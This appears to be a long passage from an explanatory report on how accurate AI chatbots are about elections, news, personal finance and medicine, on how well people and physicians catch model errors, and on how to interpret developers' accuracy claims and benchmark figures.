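Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, reported a much higher figure. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The study's headline failure rate of 90% also counts bias and poor choice of sources, so it does not measure factual errors alone.

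In early 2024, experts at a testing event rated about half of chatbots' election answers inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. Later tests have mostly found lower rates of inaccuracy, but their questions and grading rules differ too much to measure the improvement. Web search may explain part of it, since models without search were common in 2024 and search should help most with facts that change.

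### Answers about the news

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters) and the BBC published the largest study of chatbots' answers about news. Journalists in several countries and languages asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current events in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. That figure covers more than factual errors. Serious sourcing faults affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%.

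The study followed a smaller BBC test from early 2025, which the BBC had promised to repeat. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* suggests that future rounds should also measure how often people make similar mistakes. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much worse a chatbot's answer is than an ordinary news summary. Some errors are serious even without a comparison. For example, The Decoder recalls that Microsoft's Bing chatbot misread a journalist's court reports and accused him of the crimes he had covered.

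The models in these studies are now about 18 months old or older. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that models did worse in Hindi in the February 2026 Stanford test, which used questions about BBC reports. Only one of the six BBC regional services in the test publishes in English, but nine of the ten websites the models cited most were mainly in English, with English Wikipedia first. An English-language source may be less detailed than a local one or give a different figure, so a question about events in India can get an answer based on foreign accounts.

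### Questions built on false claims

Some of the most alarming results come from tests that deliberately give chatbots a falsehood. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that the ten leading chatbots returned false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). NewsGuard bases its questions on false claims already in circulation, so the 35% measures how often chatbots return false claims when asked about a rumor. It greatly overstates how often they are wrong about the news in general.

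A newer test gave better results. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They were also more likely than the search engines to challenge a false story (Abu-Fadel, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, 2026). This comparison matters because many people would go back to a search engine if they stopped asking a chatbot.

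The June election study included five loaded questions per state, which produced similar results. The models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English responses and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 1% and 2%, respectively. They did best on well-known claims about past fraud, which journalists had already checked many times. Only Grok refuted the claim in a vaguer question about collecting other people's ballots in North Carolina.

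New rumors are harder for chatbots to check because there may be no reliable information about them to find. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots in August about fake images and false claims that were spreading online, and several models gave misinformation. Some did so even after Full Fact had published its own fact checks. Full Fact deliberately chose hard cases, but they resemble a common use, since people often ask chatbots about something they have just seen and doubt.

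### Personal finance

Independent evidence about personal finance is thinner and older. *Can you trust AI?*, by the British consumer organization Which?, reports a 2025 test of six AI tools and a survey of 4,189 UK adults. About one in six AI users surveyed often or always relied on AI for financial advice. TechRound lists test scores of 70% for Google's AI Overviews, 69% for Gemini, 68% for Copilot, 64% for ChatGPT and 55% for Meta AI. These scores are for the overall quality of advice on a range of consumer topics, so 64% doesn't mean that 36% of the answers were false.

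Several of the errors involved rules that apply only to some people. Which? found that ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, the group of European countries without border checks between them. It is mandatory for travelers who need a visa, but most British visitors don't need one. Copilot wrongly stated that passengers always get a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight. Meta AI gave the wrong time limits and compensation amounts for delays.

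Tax questions have the same difficulty, since the answer depends on the year, the country and the person's circumstances. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested models on questions about UK public services, including one on capital gains tax. The quality of every model's answers varied greatly, with a long tail of bad ones, so even a model that does well on average can give a taxpayer a bad answer. Giving the models sample answers to imitate, a common way to improve results, made their replies shorter and less accurate.

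The most costly mistake in the Which? test came when testers asked for advice about investing in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, and deliberately gave the annual allowance as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both gave advice without correcting the figure, and someone who followed it could have paid in £5,000 too much and broken the tax authority's rules. Savers who misremember the allowance need that correction, but most people who ask about ISAs don't start with the wrong limit, so the result is weak evidence of how often such advice is wrong.

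## Do the people who use the answers notice the errors?

People who check a model's answers catch some errors and miss many, and most high-stakes uses depend on such checks. In recent experiments, physicians often gave up a correct answer when the model's wrong answer seemed to have a source. Members of the public caught between about 40% and 80% of planted errors, depending on what they could check them against.

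### What a reviewer adds

The share of answers that are still wrong after a review is

errors that get through = error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, so 2% of the answers are still wrong after review. Now suppose the developer releases a better model that is wrong only 1% of the time. The reviewer, who now seldom finds an error, checks less carefully and catches only 20% of them, so 0.8% of the answers are still wrong after review. The error rate after review has fallen by a factor of only 2.5, although the model's own error rate has fallen by a factor of 5.

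A more accurate model can leave more errors after review if the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. If the first model made errors in 5% of its answers and a very careful reviewer caught 90% of them, 0.5% of the answers would still be wrong. If a new model had an error rate of 2% but the reviewer caught only half of its errors, 1% would still be wrong. A hospital or law firm therefore needs to know what share of errors its staff catch when errors are as rare as they are with the new model.

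### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review's clearest example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

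| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time. The experiment shows how strongly a bad suggestion can sway an expert, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in hospitals, because the AI product was simulated and its error rate was high.

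Training people to evaluate a model's output does not fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

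If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. But because both groups had AI advice, part of the gap may come from the good advice that one group missed rather than from physicians abandoning what they would have decided alone.

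In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by having each physician answer every question twice. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions on their own, then saw the answer and sources given by CORA, a retrieval-augmented system, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

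The physicians did much worse as a safeguard against CORA's errors. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physician switched to a wrong answer in 17 of them. Most of these changes happened when the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong one | Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong |
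|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had good reason to give weight to the citations. When most of the physicians rating a question thought a citation supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. But relying on citations also made them give up right answers in the few cases where a wrong answer had a convincing source. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers had supporting citations. Some physicians may have been persuaded by the answer first and then judged its citations more favorably, although they were instructed to judge the two separately.

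Experts seem to follow wrong AI advice less often on some tasks. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts estimating the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they dropped a correct judgment because of wrong AI advice, and in 29 they corrected a wrong one. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate was higher than 7% among those where it was wrong. Time pressure did not change how often experts dropped a correct judgment, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

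### Why wrong answers look right

Models write fluently even when they are wrong, so readers don't get the warning that a colleague's vague or clumsy answer would give. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), Sam Illingworth recalls asking Claude to summarize a study of poetry workshops. The summary included the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Such a precise figure makes a claim look as though someone has checked it, but the study had not looked at memory, and Illingworth noticed the error only because he had written the study.

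Citations have a similar effect. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even if the researchers had chosen them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. That may be because they found the citations irrelevant, or because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check.

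Few people check the answers. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center analysis of browsing data from 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They also clicked on ordinary search results about half as often when a summary appeared (8% of visits, compared with 15%). Many of these searches were probably trivial, and a person who wants to know an actor's age has little reason to open the source.

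Chatbot users open sources somewhat more often. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) measured how often people hovered over or clicked on references in several chatbots. ChatGPT's users did so most, but hovered over only about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Users were satisfied with most of the chatbots, including some whose references were less accurate.

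People also skip checks because checking takes time. A reader can easily check a quotation against its source, but fully checking a diagnosis or a legal conclusion may mean redoing the research, which removes most of the reason for using the model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. Reviewers are therefore likely to check least carefully where a check would take longest. The lawyer in the Farris case, for example, did not properly check his AI draft.

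### What models know and what people think they know

A model often has some internal indication that an answer is doubtful, but the reader sees only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information fails to reach readers. Their 301 participants read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

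For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People had more confidence in longer explanations, but these did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score on the same comparison was 54% for long explanations and 57% for a bare sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", a negligible difference. Training a model to write longer answers may therefore increase people's trust without giving them better reason for it.

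The wording had a large effect on people's ratings. They rated answers that began "I am not sure" lowest, those that began "I am somewhat sure" higher, and those that began "I am sure" highest. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

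Matching the wording did not make people's own answers more accurate, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning is more useful to a nurse who can call a pharmacist than to someone at home with nobody to ask. The models in the study are old, but the main finding is about how people read, which has probably changed less.

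### What helps, and what it costs

Showing people the relevant passage seems to be one of the best ways to help them check answers. Irons, Cooper and colleagues asked 162 members of the public to judge answers about three articles on endangered animals (*To Believe or Not To Believe*, 2026). About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw a second model's explanation of the answer.

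The study gives the time per correct judgment, the overall accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted. From the last two, we can work out roughly how many errors each group caught and how many correct answers it wrongly rejected:

| What people could consult | Seconds per answer | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 74% | 9% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33 | 81% | 16% |
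| A model's explanation | 25 | 40% | 2% |

If 5% of a model's answers were wrong, people with these catch rates would miss errors in about 1.3%, 1.0% and 3.0% of all answers. The real figures would probably be higher, because people who find an error in one answer in twenty have less reason to stay alert than people who find one in every third answer. The group shown paragraphs also rejected more correct answers, which someone would have to check again. For answers that summarized or combined several facts, people did best with the full article.

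The explanations worked poorly partly because of how the researchers produced them. They instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A model that presented evidence for and against each answer might do less harm. Participants who saw explanations were as confident in their judgments as the others, so they did not realize they were missing more errors.

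*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. A source can expose an error only if someone opens it and it contradicts the answer. An unopened source only makes the answer look more credible, which could reconcile this result with the finding that even random citations increase trust. Contradictions within an explanation also made people less likely to rely on a wrong answer, so a product that hides them may remove a useful warning.

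Warnings about particular answers can help professionals. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians. Half of them saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light color for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three models of different families. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

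Running three more models on every recommendation adds to the cost, and the trial can't show whether the effect came from the general figure or the individual ratings. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than natural ones. Like other automatic checkers, the extra models would miss an error that they shared with ChatGPT.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw a confidence label or percentage, some saw sources and some saw neither. These indicators had a small effect on how accurate people thought the answer was. After people learned whether the answer was right, the indicators no longer affected how much they trusted the chatbot.

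One reason may be that people disagree about what confidence means. In eight interviews for the same study, some people read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others read it as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. The label was meant to guide checking, but one person thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but reject more right ones.

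A more demanding method forces people to take a second look, for example by making them record their own answer before they see the model's. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that such measures can reduce overreliance. The dermatology experiment suggests that this method has limits, since those physicians recorded their own answers first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct ones. The method also takes a lot of time, because people have to do the work before getting any help.

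An organization can measure how often its staff catch errors by mixing answers with known errors into the ones they review. If they catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones and be about as rare, so planting a hundred may take months if the model is accurate.

### What the public believes

Most people who use chatbots know that the tools make mistakes. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. About four in five said they had received false or inaccurate answers in the past 30 days. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated chatbots an average of 3.4 for accuracy and 3.1 for trustworthiness.

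Only 39 of the 1,000 said they never checked answers, but only 14 said they always did. The most common method was to look for more information online, which would not show up in a count of clicks on a chatbot's own sources. People probably overstate how much they check. Although 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy, participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues were only a little better than chance at a similar task.

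In a Pew survey from August 2026, 57% of people who get news from chatbots likewise said they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). This figure can include only errors that people noticed, or thought they noticed, so it may miss the most harmful ones. Knowing about the errors has not stopped more people from getting news this way, since the share of US adults who do so at least sometimes rose from 9% in 2025 to 15% in 2026.

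Fewer people use chatbots for information about voting, but the numbers are still large. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to find out how to register. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) gives a lower figure of 8% from a Pew survey, at least partly because Pew counted only people who were already using chatbots for election information.

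Twelve percent of US adults is about 32 million people. Suppose half of them went ahead and each asked one question about how to vote. In the October test of seven chatbots, 5.9% of answers about voting logistics contained an error that could have misled a voter. At that rate, nearly a million people would have received such an answer, and the number who acted on it would depend on how many checked it.

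People who are least able to check AI answers may also trust them most. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust in AI health information among adults without regular access to care. Although these adults have the most to gain from a good answer, they are less likely to have a doctor who could catch and correct a mistake. The patient study by Bean and colleagues suggests that many could not catch mistakes themselves, since its participants often failed to pick out the chatbot's correct suggestions.

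There is little direct evidence on whether disclaimers or publicity make people check answers more often. The fake cases in *Mata v. Avianca* were widely reported in 2023, yet courts have since recorded more than 2,000 decisions involving hallucinated material. Many more people use AI now, so publicity may have prevented some errors even though the total has grown. The physicians in Pakistan had received far more than a one-line disclaimer, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

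Another weakness of a general warning is that it applies equally to every answer. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people were already skeptical of the medical answers, whichever indicator they saw. Such skepticism protects people from some wrong answers but can lead them to ignore a correct instruction to go to hospital.

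## How do developers' claims compare with independent measurements?

A developer's accuracy figure can be correct for the test it came from and still mislead readers who apply it to questions the test did not cover. Independent tests often produce less favorable results. But outsiders make mistakes too, and most have underestimated AI progress since early 2025.

### Three questions to ask about a claim

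*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's HAI institute, recommends asking exactly what the claim is, what the developer tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

Readers have to decide whether a developer's claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic. A construct is an abstract quality, such as intelligence or reasoning, that people can only infer from measurements. High scores on an arithmetic test are good evidence that a model can replace a calculator, but poor evidence that it is intelligent. Claims about factual reliability can be of either kind. The share of false statements in 500 answers is a criterion, but dependability is closer to a construct because it also covers questions that nobody has asked yet.

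For the third question, the guide lists five kinds of validity. For a claim that a chatbot is accurate about medicine, they would mean roughly the following:

- Content validity: the test covers the relevant cases, including children and rare diseases.
- Criterion validity: the scores agree with a measure that people already trust, such as review by physicians.
- Construct validity: the test measures medical knowledge and not skill at multiple-choice questions.
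- External validity: the results carry over to messages from real patients.
- Consequential validity: relying on the score does not put some groups of patients at a disadvantage.

The guide's main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only about 65% of them correctly. Salaudeen and colleagues considered three claims that a high score might seem to support:

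| Claim about the model | Does a high GPQA score support it? |
|---|---|
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences | Mostly |
| It can answer graduate-level questions across specialized sciences | Only partly, since the test covers three sciences in one format |
| It has general graduate-level reasoning ability | Largely not, since the test includes no reasoning outside science |

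OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 96% on the hardest 198 questions. This is excellent evidence for the first claim but adds little support for the third, because the test still covers the same range of questions.

The method can show that a claim lacks support, but not that it is false. A model that does well on GPQA may also reason well about philosophy, but only a philosophy test would show whether it does. The method also requires judgment. Salaudeen and colleagues describe their own ratings of GPQA as subjective.

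### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. The score was 298 out of 400, well above the pass mark.

Eric Martínez examined the percentile in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). A score of 298 comes close to the 90th percentile among people who take the exam in February. But many of those people failed the previous July and are trying again, so they tend to score lower than test takers in general. Martínez estimated how GPT-4 would rank in other groups:

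| Compared with | Percentile overall | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| July test takers | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

The last two rows depend on statistical assumptions, because Martínez had to estimate how those groups' scores were distributed. Martínez also reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how OpenAI's graders had marked the essays.

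The same score of 298 therefore puts GPT-4 ahead of nine in ten test takers or slightly below the middle, depending on whom it is compared with. The last row is the most relevant to a client who might otherwise hire a lawyer, because lawyers have passed the exam. Even a correct percentile would have been poor evidence that GPT-4 is reliable in legal research. In the Stanford test of 2024, GPT-4 without search hallucinated more often than any of the specialist legal tools.

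### "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims"

On May 5, 2026, OpenAI made GPT‑5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the launch announcement, reports that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on "high-stakes prompts" in areas such as medicine, law and finance. It also reports 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

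The 52.5% reduction is relative, so it could mean that false claims fell from 10% of all claims to 4.75%, or from 1% to 0.475%. A lawyer who relied on 40 statements from the new model would get about two false ones in the first case and probably none in the second. The announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and risks, shows them only in a chart.

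OpenAI ran the test itself, on prompts it chose for their difficulty. A language model with web access checked the answers for factual errors. Such graders make mistakes, but random ones would probably make the improvement look smaller. Suppose the true error rates were 10% and 4.75%, and the grader caught every error but also wrongly flagged 2% of the true claims. The measured rates would be 11.8% and 6.7%, a fall of 44% instead of the true 52.5%. It would be more serious if the grader made the same factual mistakes as the new model and so missed its errors, though web access should make this less likely.

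The choice of prompts may have favored the new model. Suppose an old and a new model each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the 10 questions that the old model got wrong, the old model will fail all of them and the new one will fail about one. The new model will appear to make 90% fewer errors, although it is no better. The effect is weaker when a model's errors vary between attempts, but it could still explain part of the 37.3%, because users had flagged those conversations for errors by earlier models. It may have affected the high-stakes figure too, since OpenAI selected all its prompts to show where a model is most likely to hallucinate.

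The test is good evidence that GPT-5.5 Instant made fewer false statements on these prompts than the model it replaced. In its announcement, OpenAI also made the broader claim that the model is "more dependable". The announcement omits the system card's warning that the results do not show how often ChatGPT makes errors in ordinary use.

### An 86% hallucination rate in the same model family

Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had released its flagship model, GPT-5.5. Its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 86% at high effort, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. At maximum effort, GPT-5.5 had a net score of 20 and an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model at the time, so it must have answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly. That is 86% of the 43% it did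 not answer correctly.

The 86% rate on AA-Omniscience does not refute OpenAI's 52.5% figure. The 86% is for the flagship model, while OpenAI's figure is for GPT-5.5 Instant, which ChatGPT runs at low effort. OpenAI tested Instant on prompts like those people send to ChatGPT, whereas AA-Omniscience consists of difficult closed-book questions. OpenAI's denominator is also all the factual claims in the answers, while AA-Omniscience's is only the questions the model failed to answer correctly.

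A model could have an 86% hallucination rate and still make 52% fewer errors than its predecessor on the same test. For example, it might answer 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, answer 43 wrongly and abstain on 7. AA-Omniscience defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, which here is 43/50, or 86%, although the model was wrong on only 4.3% of the questions. If its predecessor gave 90 wrong answers, the new model made 52% fewer errors.

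The 86% figure indicates that GPT-5.5 rarely abstains when it lacks a fact, while the 52.5% figure is a reason to prefer GPT-5.5 Instant to its predecessor. A pharmacist would need to know the error rate on questions that pharmacists ask, which can't be calculated from either figure.

### Choosing the comparison

A developer can get very different percentages from the same results by changing the baseline or the unit. Aigazine, an AI news site, reports error rates from OpenAI's tests of three models in their thinking modes. The last two columns follow from the others:

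| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Fall from GPT-5.1 | Fall from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that were wrong | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 47% | 27% |
| Answers with a major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% | 34% | 21% |

GPT-5.1 was less accurate than GPT-5, so GPT-5.2's improvement looks much larger when measured against GPT-5.1 than against GPT-5. All four percentages are correct, but a company could choose to advertise the 47% while a critic cites the 21%.

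Whether errors were counted per claim or per answer mattered even more for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had flagged for errors. Its individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct", but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. (The 23% probably means 23% fewer errors, since a model that already got 90% of its claims right could not become 23% more likely to be right.) OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer. If errors were independent, about a quarter more claims would produce this result.

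### Unflattering results in system cards

OpenAI itself published the 3% figure, and its system cards include other unfavorable results, which suggests they are not purely marketing. For example, the GPT-5.5 card reports a possible rise in fabricated facts on ordinary ChatGPT prompts, though OpenAI suspects that its method of removing personal details caused some false alarms.

OpenAI began adjusting its scores on HealthBench, its test of health conversations, because longer answers can earn more points without being more useful. Of the five models in the GPT-5.5 system card, GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score, 64.2, and the lowest adjusted score, 50.9. OpenAI highlights GPT-5.5's gain of 2.5 points over GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5's adjusted score of 56.5 was still below the original GPT-5's 57.7.

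Later cards include similar admissions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, reports that the share of acceptable replies in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores after finding that it had set up the test wrongly. It added that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". Anthropic has disclosed that Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers than its predecessor on AA-Omniscience's public questions.

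These disclosures give some reason to trust the favorable results published with them. They don't replace outside tests, because the developer chooses what to measure and which results to include in the announcement.

### Forecasts that were too low

Discounting every optimistic claim about AI would also have been a mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd suggests that if they predicted something within six months, a reader should have expected it in six to 18 months.

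| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Median AI researcher, December 2024: AI solves a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | September 2026 |

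Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most other people's. They were still too low, partly because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and Todd gave too much weight to the possibility that it would slow down again.

The largest misses were in mathematics and programming, where developers can check a result against a known answer or with software. They can train models on many such problems and reward only correct solutions. The leading models on AA-Omniscience have improved much less at recognizing when they lack a fact.

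### Near-perfect scores in physics

The best recent evidence of reliability on checkable problems comes from theoretical physics. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in different areas. Most extend a known result by known methods, and a leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The researchers gave them to five AI agents, which could write and run code, and graded only the final answers. They ran each agent once with web search and once without:

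| Agent | Solved with search | Solved without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With search, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem. At first it seemed to have got several more problems wrong than it had. The researchers consulted the specialists who wrote those problems and found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. In every case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. An independent test can therefore underrate a model as well as expose its errors. The researchers had less reason to recheck a problem when Astra's answer matched the original solution, so they could have missed an error that Astra shared with a specialist.

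The score has other limits. With one failure in 50 problems, the true failure rate could be as high as about 11%. Astra also ran at maximum effort. Some of the specialists had used AI to help solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that a model had been exposed to a solution. Even so, a physicist can now give Astra a well-defined calculation, expect the right answer nearly every time, and check the result by a different method.

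The study is also evidence about recall, because many of the problems require formulas from research papers and the agents did almost as well without search. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorized much of the physics literature. But an agent may catch a misremembered formula when its code produces an impossible result, and it would have no such check on a misremembered drug dose. The grading also covered only the numerical answer, so a correct number with an invented reference would have passed.

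Lawyers and doctors would recognize some of these errors. Without search, Astra wrongly declared two solvable problems impossible. With search, Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper and used the paper's starting values instead of those in the question, an error it did not make without search. The scores of 46 and 49 out of 50 don't measure how often these models misstate a fact in ordinary conversation.

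### True numbers that mislead

Developers often report a model's score at its best setting, which may not be the one people use. In its launch table for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives the highest score at any level of effort and notes that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly. The difference between settings is sometimes small. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 a net score on AA-Omniscience of 67 at maximum effort and 64 two settings lower. For its August models, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest effort that ChatGPT uses, because most use happens there, and capability tests at the highest. A hospital should test accuracy at the setting its staff will use.

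The total number of false claims can fall while the number of dangerous ones rises. Suppose an old model makes 200 false claims in a test, four of them dangerous, and a new one makes 95, eight of them dangerous. The new model makes 52.5% fewer false claims but twice as many dangerous ones. There is no evidence that this happened with GPT-5.5 Instant, but readers could not detect it from a single percentage. OpenAI could report factual errors by severity, as it already does for some misbehavior. When it tested GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, it used a scale from 0 to 4 and reported that 0.01% of cases reached level 3 and none reached level 4.

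Old results also remain in circulation, and both critics and vendors can misuse them. Critics might quote Stanford's hallucination rates for the legal tools of 2024, and vendors might quote OpenAI's 52.5% reduction in false claims for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI replaced that model on August 6, three months after making the claim. It says GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual errors by roughly another 60%. If the two high-stakes reductions compounded, Sol would make about 81% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant. This estimate is rough because OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice in between and may have changed its tests.

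### A checklist for accuracy claims

Someone who reads an accuracy claim can ask:

1. Which model and version is it about, and do people still use it?
2. What counts as an error? "Hallucination-free" may mean only that the links work.
3. What is the percentage a percentage of: claims, answers, or questions the model failed to answer correctly?
4. If the claim is about an improvement, what were the rates before and after, and what was the baseline?
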